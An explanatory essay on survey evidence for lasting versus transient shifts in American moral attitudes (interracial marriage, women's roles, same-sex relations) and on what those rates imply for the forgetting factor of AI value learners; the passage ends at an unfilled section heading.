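# How fast lasting changes in moral attitudes happen, compared with fads and moral panics, and what this implies for how quickly AI value learners should forget

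## What the surveys measure and what a forgetting rate does

Some shifts in the public's average moral attitudes build up over decades and are still in place a generation later. Others vanish within a year or two, as often happens with a moral panic (a burst of widespread alarm about a group or practice, out of proportion to the measurable harm) or a fad (a practice that people take up quickly and then quickly abandon). Long-running surveys, most of them American, have recorded both kinds of change. The difference matters for the design of value learners, which are AI systems that estimate what people value from their judgements, choices or feedback and keep updating the estimate. Their designers must decide how much weight to give older judgements. Reducing that weight faster helps the system drop values that people have given up, but also makes it more likely to mistake a brief scare for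 a lasting change.

Many designers never explicitly choose a forgetting rate. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual methods for fine-tuning large language models on human preferences assume the preferences are fixed. A developer who collects comparisons between pairs of answers over several years, and trains on all of them, gives the oldest the same weight as the newest, so a real change of mind looks like labelling noise. The paper's remedy multiplies each comparison's contribution to the training loss by γ^(T−t−1), where T is the present, t is the time of the judgement and γ is a number between 0 and 1. When preferences drifted in the paper's tests, this method beat ones that ignore time, and it matched the standard method when preferences stayed fixed. But the drift was artificial. In some experiments, for instance, the researchers switched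 from one reward model (a program that scores answers) to another partway through the data. The tests therefore support discounting old judgements where preferences drift, but estimating how fast human moral preferences drift requires surveys.

### The survey series

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run the General Social Survey (GSS) since 1972. The GSS is a repeated cross-section, meaning that each round asks a new sample of adults the same questions. According to NORC's *What's New in 2024*, the survey's policy is to keep the wording of old questions unchanged, so that a change in results should reflect a change in the public. Gallup, a polling firm, still asks some questions it first asked in the 1930s. The Pew Research Center has moved most of its American polling from the telephone to the American Trends Panel, a standing group of randomly recruited adults.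 Pew's *Methodology* reports that 3,554 of the 4,173 panelists sampled for the July 2026 wave responded.

A panel survey asks the same people the same question several times, so it can show who changed their mind. Repeated cross-sectional surveys ask different people each time, so they show only the net change. If a tenth of the public moves from approval to disapproval while another tenth moves the other way, the cross-sectional results stay the same. However, repeated interviews can make a topic more salient to panel members, an effect called conditioning. Pew Research Center (2019) considers this a minor threat in panels that cover many subjects.

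Sampling error limits how small a change any of these series can detect. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,001 adults for its May 2026 poll and gives a margin of error of ±4 percentage points. A comparison between two such polls carries the error of both, so the margin on the difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, and a three-point movement from one year to the next may be only sampling error. The share of Americans who told Gallup that the country's moral values were getting better moved much more than that, from 14% in 2024 to 29% in 2025 and back to 15% in 2026. The question asks about the country as a whole rather than any particular practice, but the figures show a transient swing, a shift that mostly returns to its earlier level. A pollster who asked only in 2024 and 2026 would have recorded a rise of one point. The latest GSS rounds were in 2022 and 2024, and a series with two-year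 gaps can miss such a swing.

Errors from a change of survey method are harder to deal with than sampling error, because a larger sample does not reduce them. Between 2009 and 2014, Pew Research Center's telephone polls found that just under two-thirds of Americans saw a lot of discrimination against gays and lesbians. Pew then ran an experiment in which it randomly assigned half the respondents to answer by phone and half online. The figure was 62% by phone and 48% online. The gap arose because people answered an interviewer differently than they answered online, which survey researchers call a mode effect, and not because opinion had changed. Sensitive topics, including many moral questions, are especially prone to mode effects. By contrast, when Pew ran a similar test in 2017, views of the 2010 health care law came out at 48% in both modes.

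The GSS has the same difficulty in its most recent rounds. Its interviewers worked mostly face to face until 2018, the pandemic forced the survey onto the web in 2021, and the 2022 and 2024 rounds mixed the two. *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs* (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment inside the 2022 round, in which NORC offered some randomly chosen households the web questionnaire first and others an interview first. Among people who answered in the first mode offered, many questions showed gaps of more than ten points between the two groups. After NORC followed up nonrespondents in the other mode, 83% of the differences fell within three points. This is reassuring about the order in which NORC offers the modes, but it does not establish that a mixed survey is comparable with the earlier face-to-face ones, and there is some evidence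 of a break. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey*, a preprint, compares 143 attitude questions from 2022 and 2024 with a 2016–2018 baseline and finds that interview answers are closer to the baseline than web answers on 70% of them. Demographic differences between the two groups do not fully explain the pattern. NORC asks users to warn readers that apparent changes since 2021 may come from the method.

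From 2021, Gallup ran parallel phone and web versions of its monthly polls. It found that switching to the web would disturb many of its trends, and kept the polls on the telephone. In January 2024 it handed the interviewing to an outside company, after three months of paired surveys in which most results showed no significant difference. The handover cannot explain the swing described above, because all three readings came after it.

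### How the Implicit Association Test works

Surveys record explicit attitudes, the ones people report when asked. Project Implicit, a website open to any volunteer, also collects implicit attitudes using the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Researchers infer these attitudes from how quickly a person pairs groups with good and bad words. In the age test, for example, the respondent sorts faces and words with two keys. In one part, young faces share a key with pleasant words and old faces share the other with unpleasant words. In another part, the faces switch keys. Someone who sorts faster when young faces share a key with pleasant words gets a score that indicates an automatic preference for the young.

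Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, set out a scoring procedure that works as follows:

1. Delete every response slower than 10 seconds, and drop any respondent who gave more than a tenth of their responses in under 300 milliseconds.
2. Replace the time for each wrong answer with the average correct time in that block of trials plus a penalty of 600 milliseconds.
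3. Subtract the mean response time under one pairing from the mean under the other, and divide by the standard deviation of that respondent's own times across both.
4. Do this once for the practice blocks and once for the test blocks, and average the two results.

A respondent who averages 750 milliseconds under one pairing and 900 under the other, with a standard deviation of 300, scores (900 − 750)/300 = 0.5. A score of zero means equal speed, and psychologists describe a population whose average approaches zero as moving toward neutrality. Dividing by the standard deviation adjusts for slow respondents, who produce large raw differences whatever their associations. Under the older scoring methods, effect size correlated with general slowness at between 0.16 and 0.30 on average. Greenwald and colleagues' new score brought that correlation close to zero.

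With the new scoring, IAT scores correlated with self-reported attitudes at roughly 0.36 for race and 0.17 for age, compared with almost 0.8 for a choice between presidential candidates. A trend in IAT scores therefore cannot substitute for a trend in self-reports, or the reverse. People who have taken an IAT before also tend to score lower, and the new scoring reduces this effect without removing it.

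Project Implicit's weakest point for studying change is its sample. Greenwald and colleagues say that their web volunteers do not represent any definable population, and the number of visitors depends on publicity. An earlier version of the site, at Yale, received over 150,000 visits in the five days after two television programmes featured the test in March 2000. A different mix of visitors can shift the average even if nobody's attitude changes. But the site collects far more data than most surveys. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (Charlesworth and Banaji, 2019) used 4.4 million tests from American respondents, and Charlesworth explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Attitudes Improve for Sex and Race. Disability and Age?* that the site gathers data minute by minute. Project Implicit can therefore place a turning point within a year. The GSS usually cannot,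 but it is a much better guide to what the whole country thinks.

### New people or changed minds

The average attitude in a population can change because people change their minds, or because older generations die and younger ones with different views come of age. The first is called change within cohorts (groups of people born in the same years), and the second is called cohort replacement. Firebaugh, in *Where does social change come from?*, observes that most discussions assume changes in public opinion come from the first, though they may come from the second.

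Take an invented town of 300 adults, 100 in each of three generations, and count how many in each approve of some practice.

| Born | At the start | 20 years later, nobody has changed their mind | 2 years later, 20 people in each group have changed their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920–1939 | 20 | (died) | 40 |
| 1940–1959 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 1960–1979 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 1980–1999 | (not yet adult) | 80 | (not yet adult) |
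| Share of all adults | 40% | 60% | 60% |

Both routes lead from 40% to 60%, and both end with the oldest generation at 40%, the middle one at 60% and the youngest at 80%. To distinguish them, an analyst needs two surveys and must sort respondents by year of birth. People born between 1940 and 1959 stay at 40% in the first case and rise to 60% in the second. Repeated cross-sections are therefore useful here, even though each one samples different people.

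The example also shows the limit on how fast replacement can change average opinion. The town replaces a third of its adults in 20 years, or one in sixty each year, and approval is 60 points higher in the generation entering than in the one leaving, so average approval rises by one point a year. Even if every newcomer approved and nobody who died had done so, it would rise by only 1.7 points a year. A real population has a different age structure, but the order of magnitude is similar, so a jump of ten points in a year has to come from changed minds or a change in survey method. The dominant mechanism varies with the subject. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024), for instance, bases its conclusion on 56 survey questions in eight countries.

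When attitudes shift among people born in the same years, the shift may reflect the times or their age, and no amount of data can settle which. Age equals the current year minus the year of birth, so an analyst cannot vary one of the three while holding the other two fixed. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* describes this as the central issue in a literature of hundreds of articles, with little agreement on what to do about it.

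### The forgetting factor

The simplest value learner that forgets keeps a single number, such as the share of people who approve of a practice, and revises it with each new survey:

new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × new observation

The forgetting factor λ lies between 0 and 1, and the lower it is, the faster the learner forgets. Applying the rule repeatedly gives an observation k steps old a weight of (1 − λ)λ^k. Divided by the newest observation's weight, the weights add up to 1 + λ + λ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − λ). This is the memory length, roughly the number of steps of past data that still count. The half-life h is the number of steps after which an observation has lost half its weight. Solving λ^h = 0.5 gives h = ln 0.5 / ln λ.

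| λ per year | Weight of the newest survey | Memory length | Half-life | What remains of a ±4-point sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 years | 1 year | ±2.3 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 5 years | 3.1 years | ±1.3 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10 years | 6.6 years | ±0.9 |

The last column assumes one survey a year and an opinion that stays constant. Under those assumptions, averaging multiplies the error by √((1 − λ)/(1 + λ)). Engineers face the same trade-off when they track physical systems. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) describes it as a trade-off between the quick tracking of a low λ and the accuracy of a high one.

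Gallup's figures on moral values illustrate the tradeoff in choosing λ. Suppose a learner's estimate matched the 2024 poll at 14%. With λ = 0.5, the 2025 poll of 29% raises the estimate to 21.5%, and it is still about 18% a year later, when the poll has fallen back to 15%. With λ = 0.9, the estimate rises only to 15.5% and then hardly moves, which is the better result in this instance. But if the public had stayed at 29%, the learner with λ = 0.9 would have been at about 17% in 2026 and would have needed 6.6 years to cover half the distance from 14% to 29%. The 2025 poll alone could not distinguish between these two cases. A long memory also doesn't protect against a change of survey method. A permanent switch from telephone to web resembles a permanent change of opinion, and the estimate of any learner with λ below 1 will eventually absorb the full effect.

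A value of λ means little without its time unit. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, gives 0.95 to 0.99 as typical values for quantities that vary slowly, but these are per time step of a control system. At 0.99 per day, the memory length is 100 days, and a year-old judgement has less than 3% of the weight of a new one. The formula describes how the data are weighted, and a large model does not necessarily forget at the same rate. *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which, when the model had far more parameters than data points, errors were almost identical with λ = 0.9 and with no forgetting.

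For choosing λ, a lasting change is a shift in the average attitude that is still largely in place many years later. The analyst has to choose and state how many years. "Lasting" describes only duration. An unjust attitude can persist for centuries, and a concern that fades within a year may have had good grounds. This is easy to miss in the technical literature. Son and colleagues introduce their method with the thought that "what was wrong then might be right now", but their algorithm aims to learn the preferences people hold at time T. A good forgetting rate brings a learner closer to those preferences, whether or not they are better than the ones they replaced.

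## Interracial marriage and women's roles: change across generations

### Approval of interracial marriage

When Gallup first asked Americans about marriage between white and Black people, in September 1958, 4% approved. In July 2021, the latest reading in the series, 94% approved, as Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* reports. Approval rose by 90 points in just under 63 years, an average of 1.4 points a year.

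| Poll | Approve | Average change per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 4% | |
| 1968 | 20% | +1.6 points |
| 1978 | 36% | +1.6 |
| 1983 | 43% | +1.5 |
| 1991 | 48% | +0.6 |
| 1994 | 48% | 0 |
| 1997 | 64% | +6.7 |
| 2002 | 65% | +0.2 |
| 2004 | 76% | +5.4 |
| 2013 | 87% | +1.2 |
| 2021 | 94% | +0.9 |

Gallup's *In U.S., 87% Approve of Black-White Marriage, vs. 4% in 1958* calls the rise in approval generally linear, which is fair over decades but not from poll to poll. Approval rose from 48% in September 1994 to 64% by early 1997, then hardly moved for five years. The replacement of older people by younger ones cannot explain a jump of that size. In the invented town of the previous section, it could add at most 1.7 points a year, or about four points in the 28 months between the two polls. Either many people changed their minds in those months or the polls were not quite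 comparable.

The full results in Carroll's *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages* show some signs that the polls differed. Gallup took three days over the 1994 poll and eight weeks over the 1997 one. Between those polls, the share with no opinion fell from 15% to 9%, so approval rose by 16 points while disapproval fell by only 10. Approvers already outnumbered disapprovers in 1991, by 48% to 42%. Gallup also changed the question's wording over the years (the polls from 1968 to 1978 asked about "whites and non-whites"), but the results don't jump when the wording changes.

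For most of the period, the slow rise in approval was among white respondents. In 1968, 56% of Black respondents approved, compared with 17% of white respondents, and white approval did not reach a majority until 1997. By 2021, the gap between white and non-white adults was three percentage points.

In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans on interracial marriage, about three decades before a majority of Americans approved of it. A year after the ruling, only one in five approved. Approval rose by 1.6 points a year in both the decade before 1968 and the decade after, so the series shows no faster rise after the ruling. But the series has only one reading from before 1967, so it cannot show how approval would have changed without the ruling.

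Many Americans in the 1960s evidently disapproved of interracial marriage without wanting it to be a crime. In January 1965, Gallup found that 48% supported laws making marriage between Black and white people a crime and 46% opposed them. Three years later, 72% disapproved of such marriages. A value learner trained on one of these questions would have formed a very different picture of public attitudes from one trained on the other. Pew Research Center's *Intermarriage in the U.S. 50 Years After Loving v. Virginia* (2017) found that 39% of adults thought the rise in interracial marriage was good for society, at a time when nearly nine in ten approved of Black-white marriage. The share who would oppose a close relative marrying someone of another race had fallen steeply. These surveys measured explicit attitudes, and implicit attitudes toward race may not have changed with them.

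The American timescale does not apply everywhere. In 1968, Gallup asked people in 13 countries whether they personally approved of interracial marriage, and 21% of Swedes and 25% of the French disapproved, compared with 72% of Americans.

### Women's roles: a rise, a stall and a recovery

Since 1977, the GSS has asked whether people agree that everyone is much better off if the man achieves outside the home and the woman looks after the home and family (variable name FEFAM). The shares below come from the answer counts for each round in a public tabulation, *fefam*, and leave out people who gave no answer.

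| Round | Disagree or strongly disagree | People who answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 34% | 1,503 |
| 1985 | 52% | 1,502 |
| 1994 | 65% | 1,916 |
| 2000 | 59% | 1,804 |
| 2010 | 64% | 1,418 |
| 2018 | 74% | 1,545 |
| 2021 | 80% | 2,708 |
| 2022 | 76% | 2,348 |
| 2024 | 70% | 2,162 |

These shares are unweighted, meaning they haven't been adjusted to make the sample resemble the population. The difference is probably small in most years. In 2016, agreement was 27.5% in the raw counts, and Bowling Green State University's *Attitudes on Women's Roles in the Home* reports 27%.

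Disagreement with the traditional view rose by 31 points between 1977 and 1994, or 1.8 points a year, which is faster than the average for interracial marriage. It then stayed between 59% and 65% in every round from 1994 to 2010, before rising again to 74% in 2018. The same pattern appears in an index that David Cotter, Joan Hermsen and Reeve Vanneman built from FEFAM and three related GSS items, which counts each respondent's egalitarian answers from zero to four. Writing on The Society Pages, a sociology website, Cotter describes a rapid rise up to the mid-1990s, followed by a stall and then a further rise.

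An analyst looking at the series in 2008 could reasonably have thought that the change was over, because FEFAM had gone 14 years without a net gain. An analysis of GSS data for the Council on Contemporary Families (2017) later found signs of a retreat among the young, with some adults aged 18 to 25 more conservative on a few questions in 2014 than people of that age had been in 1994. The change eventually resumed, but for more than a decade an analyst could not have told from the series whether the stall was temporary.

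The latest figures raise the same difficulty. Disagreement fell from 80% in 2021 to 70% in 2024, which is below the 2018 level. Six points of that fall came between the last two rounds. If those rounds were simple random samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.6 points. The GSS uses a more complicated sample, so the true margin is larger, but sampling error alone is an unlikely explanation. The survey's move to the web may have inflated the 2021 peak. But if web respondents give more egalitarian answers, the 2024 figure, which is partly based on web responses, is also somewhat too high, and the true fall since 2018 is larger than it looks. A similar fall has reversed once before. The share dropped by almost six points between 1998 and 2000 and had recovered nearly all of it by 2006. Reeves and Downey (2024), in *No, young men are not turning away from gender equality*,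 found steadily rising support among young and old of both sexes, but they wrote before the 2024 data came out. Another round or two of the survey should show whether the latest fall is also temporary.

Reeves and Downey also point to questions the GSS no longer asks. After 1998 it stopped asking whether women should run their homes and leave running the country to men, since only 15% still thought so. In 2010, when 96% said they would vote for a qualified woman for president, it dropped that question too. It also stopped asking about a law against interracial marriage. Kiley and Vaisey (2020) note in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* that more than 40% of Americans supported such a law in 1972, but hardly anyone did three decades later. Long-running surveys tend to drop questions when a change is complete, so anyone who uses only the remaining questions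 to estimate how often moral change lasts will miss some of the clearest cases.

### Splitting the change between generations and changed minds

Firebaugh's linear method divides a trend like these into cohort replacement and change within cohorts. The analyst pools all the surveys and fits one equation:

approval = a + b × (year of survey) + c × (year of birth)

Here b is the yearly change in approval among people born in the same year, and c is the difference in approval, within one survey, between people born a year apart. Then:

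change within cohorts ≈ b × (years between the first and last survey)

cohort replacement ≈ c × (change in the average year of birth)

The two parts should add up to roughly the observed change. If they do not, straight lines are a poor description of the data.

Gallup's figures by age allow a rough version of this for interracial marriage.

| Age | 1991 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 64% | 98% |
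| 30–49 | 56% | 97% |
| 50 and over | 27% | 91% |

People aged 30 to 49 in 1991 were 60 to 79 in 2021. Their approval rose from 56% to probably about 91%, the figure for everyone over 50. That rise of 35 points in 30 years makes b about 1.2 points a year. For c, if the middle ages of the youngest and oldest groups are 24 and 65, the groups are 41 birth years apart. The gap in approval between them was 37 points in 1991 (0.9 points per birth year) and 7 points in 2021 (0.17), so c averages about 0.54. If the average adult was about three years older in 2021 than in 1991, the average birth year moved forward by 27 years. Replacement then contributes 0.54 × 27, or about 15 points, and change within cohorts contributes 35.

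The total of 50 points exceeds the observed rise from 48% to 94% by four, partly because a single value of c cannot describe a gap between generations that nearly closed. Replacement would contribute 24 points with the 1991 slope and 5 with the 2021 slope, so changed minds account for the larger part in either case. A simpler comparison also supports this. Everyone over 50 in 2021 was at least 20 in 1991, when no age group's approval exceeded 64%. If nobody had changed their mind, approval among the over-50s could hardly have reached 91% in 2021. People who approve may live longer, and immigrants have joined the older group, but neither is likely to account for the 27-point difference.

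Approval of interracial marriage is the best-known example of slow moral change in the United States. After 1991, it rose mainly because adults changed their minds, not because younger generations replaced older ones. Even so, it rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a year.

For women's roles, the balance between people changing their minds and generations replacing one another seems to have shifted over time. The rise of 1.8 points a year before 1994 is slightly more than replacement could produce in the invented town, which means that many people must have changed their minds. In the later period, according to The Society Pages, the average within each generation showed little trend, and the overall average seems to have moved because the Greatest Generation (people born in the first decades of the twentieth century) departed and Millennials arrived.

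That explanation fits the whole period since 2000 better than the fastest part. Disagreement with the FEFAM statement rose by 0.8 points a year between 2000 and 2016. If a sixtieth of adults are replaced each year, as in the invented town, replacement alone would require disagreement to be about 50 points higher among the people entering than among those leaving, which is a large but conceivable gap. The rise from 2010 to 2018 was 1.3 points a year, which would require a gap of more than 75 points. Either some people also changed their minds in those years or sampling error exaggerated the rise.

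Generational replacement also moves the average less as generations grow more alike. In 1977, the gap between the Greatest Generation and the Baby Boomers on the four-item index was nearly as large as the change in the average from then until 2016. The gaps between Boomers, Generation X and Millennials are barely as large as the change from 2012 to 2016 alone. When Millennials replace Boomers, the average will move much less than it did when Boomers replaced their grandparents. In *Beyond the Stalled Gender Revolution*, Shu and Meagher analysed 45,125 GSS respondents from 1977 to 2016 and found that changes in people's individual characteristics accounted for almost 78% of the differences between cohorts, which is a reason to be careful about treating year of birth as a cause in itself. On that reading, replacement keeps moving an attitude in one direction only while the make-up of each new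 generation keeps changing.

### Whether adults change their minds for good

To find out whether people who change their minds stay changed, Kiley and Vaisey, sociologists at Duke University, used three panels of adults that the GSS ran alongside its usual samples. The GSS interviewed each panel three times, about two years apart, in 2006–2010, 2008–2012 and 2010–2014.

Kiley and Vaisey compare two accounts of why a person's answer to the same question changes over time. Under active updating, the new answer combines the previous one with the effect of whatever the person has experienced since, so each change becomes the new starting point. Under settled dispositions, each person has a fixed baseline, formed early in life, and passing influences shift their answers away from it. Their answers may change often, but the changes do not last.

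The accounts make different predictions about the third interview. Suppose a woman approves of a practice in 2006 and disapproves in 2008. If she is updating, the best guess for 2010 is that she still disapproves, and her 2006 answer adds nothing. If her disposition is settled, both answers are equally good evidence of her baseline, so the best guess is their average, an even chance of either. Kiley and Vaisey put both possibilities into one equation:

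E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

The left side is the expected answer at the third interview, and y₁ and y₂ are the answers at the first and second. The weight φ sets how much each earlier answer counts in the prediction. At φ = 0.5 they count equally, as settled dispositions imply. As φ approaches 1, only the more recent answer counts, as active updating implies. β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third. It is zero if people answer at random and close to one if they are very consistent.

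Kiley and Vaisey fitted the equation to 183 items, once with φ free and once with φ fixed at 0.5, and compared the fits after a penalty for the extra parameter. The fixed version fit better for 75 items, about 40%, so these showed no evidence of updating. The evidence was weak for most of the rest, and most estimates of φ across all items fell between 0.5 and 0.6. More than half of the items on gender, family, race and sex showed no evidence of updating.

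Their worked example is whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them had settled dispositions, about half (129) would give the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the excess of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. This is probably an undercount, because the 129 include some people who changed for good. If p people changed for good and the others were equally likely to stay or go back, then p + (257 − p)/2 = 147, which gives p = 37, or 1.6% of the sample. That is still small, and this item's φ of 0.62 was higher than that of three-quarters of the items in the study.

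The weight φ can also be read as a forgetting rate for a learner that predicts one person's answers. The forgetting factor λ per two-year interval is the weight on the older answer divided by the weight on the newer one, or (1 − φ)/φ. At φ = 0.5, λ is 1, so the learner should forget nothing. At φ = 0.6, λ is 0.67, or about 0.82 a year. Older answers help to average out unstable responses, whether people's opinions waver or they misread the question. However, a learner that tracks the average of a large population needs less memory, because much of the individual wavering cancels out within each survey.

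Some items did show substantial updating. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ, and answers to that question can change because the president has changed. φ was 0.95 in the panel where the presidency changed hands between the first and second interviews, and 0.57 in the panel that fell entirely within Barack Obama's time in office. Gun ownership and church attendance also had high φ, and in both cases something external (a gun in the house, friends in the congregation) helps a change last.

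Gay rights was the most striking exception among moral questions, with all six items on the subject showing active updating. Kiley and Vaisey attribute this to the prominence of the issue and to the politicians of both parties who came out in favour of same-sex marriage during the study. Support for same-sex marriage in Gallup's polls rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* (2026). That is an average of 1.7 points a year, compared with 1.4 for approval of interracial marriage since 1958. Kiley and Vaisey argue that only a few attitudes can change this way at any one time, because public attention is limited. On their account, most moral questions never get that much attention, so most moral change happens slowly, through generational turnover.

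Of the 108 items that showed any updating, only 22 showed a consistent difference between younger and older respondents. Younger people updated more on most of these. For example, on whether companies should make special efforts to hire and promote women, there was no evidence of updating among people over 30. Older people updated more on eight items, including whether ageing parents should live with their children.

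Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the analysis with a different statistical method. The 2020 equation compares the accounts only by how well they predict the third answer. The newer method fits models to all three answers at once, so it also uses data from people who gave the same answer twice and then a different one. Roughly, if dispositions are settled, an answer that differs from the other two is equally likely to come at any of the three interviews. If people are updating, it comes less often at the second, because someone who changes once and stays changed gives the differing answer first or last.

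Treating each panel separately gave 536 combinations of item and panel. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of them, active updating fitted better in 16%, and 13% were inconclusive. For questions about gender, the settled share was 89%. Updating fitted better in all three panels for only three items, none of them a moral attitude: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar. The method also favoured updating, since lasting change among a small part of the sample could be enough to make it fit better.

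### Why short panels miss slow change

These results seem to conflict with the Gallup figures, in which people born in the same years moved by 35 points. The short length of the panels explains part of the conflict. A shift of 1.2 points a year within cohorts requires a net 2.3% of people to change their minds for good in each two-year interval, which is close to the smallest change the panels can detect. Kiley and Vaisey were confident on perhaps one item in five that more than 2% of the population had made a lasting change. Over four years, a drift this small is hard to separate from the much larger number of people who change their answer and then change it back, but over 30 years it adds up to a large change in the average.

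The method can also hide lasting change. Errors in recording or understanding a question look exactly like temporary changes of mind, so they pull φ toward 0.5. If the whole population moves in the same direction together, the shift shows up in the constant α and not in φ. But a few people who make large, lasting changes can raise φ even if nearly everyone else is only wavering. Vaisey and Kiley therefore say that neither of their methods can measure what proportion of people are updating, so the 2020 paper's figures of 1% or 2% of the population are rough indications at best. They add that an attitude that looked settled between 2006 and 2014 could still change permanently if circumstances changed, though they think such circumstances are rare and mostly limited to major public events.

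Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, tested the idea of settled dispositions using six much longer panels from five countries, with 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits. Unlike the GSS panels, this evidence extends beyond the United States. Lasting changes within a person were small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers fluctuated a good deal from year to year, as Kiley and Vaisey would expect. But Lersch also found strong support for the claim that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life, partly depending on their earlier experiences.

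Lasting change in individuals does not necessarily move the population average, however. If people in every generation become more traditional about family life after having children, for example, each of them changes permanently, but the average stays the same from decade to decade as long as the mix of ages does. Lersch's result therefore weakens the claim that adults' attitudes are fixed by age 18, but it does not show that people changing their minds produces most social change. The best evidence here on that question is still a comparison of the same birth years over several decades. For interracial marriage, it shows that older Americans did become more accepting over about 30 years.

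## Acceptance of same-sex relations, 1973 to 2026

### Eighteen years of little change, then thirty of rapid change

In 1973, the General Social Survey (GSS) began asking Americans about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex. Respondents choose between "always wrong", "almost always wrong", "wrong only sometimes" and "not wrong at all". The shares below come from the answer counts in the GSS *homosex* tabulation. They are unweighted and leave out people who did not know or gave no answer.

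| Round | Always wrong | Not wrong at all | People who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 73% | 11% | 1,448 |
| 1980 | 73% | 15% | 1,397 |
| 1987 | 78% | 12% | 1,750 |
| 1991 | 75% | 16% | 926 |
| 1993 | 66% | 22% | 1,012 |
| 2000 | 59% | 29% | 1,697 |
| 2004 | 58% | 31% | 868 |
| 2010 | 45% | 42% | 1,223 |
| 2018 | 33% | 57% | 1,495 |
| 2021 | 27% | 62% | 2,611 |
| 2022 | 29% | 61% | 2,249 |

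Disapproval rose slightly until 1987 and was still close to its 1973 level in 1991. The share answering "always wrong" then fell by nine points in two years, and by an average of 1.6 points a year over the next three decades. The first 18 years of data showed no sign of this decline. A value learner that lengthened its memory whenever opinion looked stable would have had its longest memory just as the change began.

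Few people have ever chosen the two middle answers. Smith (2011), reporting for NORC, found that 11% of the public chose one of them in 2010 and described opinion as highly polarised. Downey observes in *Political alignment and beliefs about homosexuality* that as "always wrong" answers declined, they were replaced almost entirely by "not wrong at all".

The latest GSS release covers 2024. In *Sexual morality*, Downey plots the series through that year, counting both "always wrong" and "almost always wrong" as opposition, and finds that opposition has risen a little since 2020. It was lowest in 2021, when the GSS moved to the web, so the change of method may account for some of the rise.

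Gallup has asked since 1996 whether the law should recognise marriages between same-sex couples as valid. Support rose from 27% that year to 71% in 2022 and 2023, and was 65% in May 2026. The rise to 71% averaged 1.7 points a year but was uneven. Support grew by an average of 1.9 points a year until 2004, slipped from 42% to 40% over the next five years, and then grew by an average of 2.4 points a year until 2022.

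Small differences between questionnaires can produce gaps as large as several years of real change. In 2004, Gallup found 33% support for same-sex marriage in early March, 42% in May and 32% in July. Only the May questionnaire had questions about gay rights and relations before the marriage question. Opinion is unlikely to have risen nine points and fallen back within four months, so the order of the questions is the more likely cause. The wording seems to have mattered less. In May 2006, Gallup asked half its sample about "homosexuals" and half about "same-sex couples", and found 39% and 42% support. *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes* (Rosenfeld, 2023) reports that the wording of the GSS marriage question changed by accident in recent rounds, so Gallup's series is the safer guide to the last few years.

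### Changed minds and new generations

Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied Firebaugh's linear method, described in the previous section, to 39,772 GSS respondents. They split the change in the share answering "not wrong at all" into three periods.

| Period | Total change (points) | Change within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
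|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +47.0 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

The two parts do not add up exactly to the total, but they show that nearly all of the acceleration came from adults who changed their minds. Change within cohorts went from −0.3 points a year in the first period to +0.9 in the second and +1.3 in the third, while replacement added 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 points a year.

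The division also shows that acceptance changed little before 1991 because two opposing trends roughly cancelled out. More accepting generations were replacing less accepting ones, but people of every age were becoming less accepting. Kranjac and Wagmiller suggest that people grew less tolerant as they aged. Ageing alone cannot explain the later rise in tolerance, because the same people kept ageing after 1991 and became more tolerant, so something about the times must have changed.

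Other researchers using different data and methods mostly agree that people changing their minds mattered more than generational replacement. Kranjac and Wagmiller cite several earlier decompositions that found this, including Baunach's 2011 study of attitudes to same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2006. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020), which analysed 13,483 adults surveyed between 1988 and 2018, attributes the rise mainly to change over the period, not to differences between generations. The Society Pages reports that support rose among both old and young between 2003 and 2013, from 17% to 31% among people born from 1928 to 1945 and from 51% to 70% among those born after 1980.

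Downey attributes more of the change to generational replacement. His model, which covers 1972 to 2024, estimates an effect for each year of birth and another for each survey year. He calls the survey-year effect a substantial contribution to the change but does not call it the main one. The longer window probably accounts for some of the disagreement, because attitudes hardened before 1990, which offsets part of the later softening, while generational replacement pushed in one direction throughout.

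Newer generations are more accepting in large part because they differ from older ones in education, religious attendance, political views, family structure, region and race. When Kranjac and Wagmiller adjusted for changes in these characteristics, the replacement effect over the full period shrank by 46%, while the change within cohorts stayed almost the same.

### Was it really faster than other moral changes?

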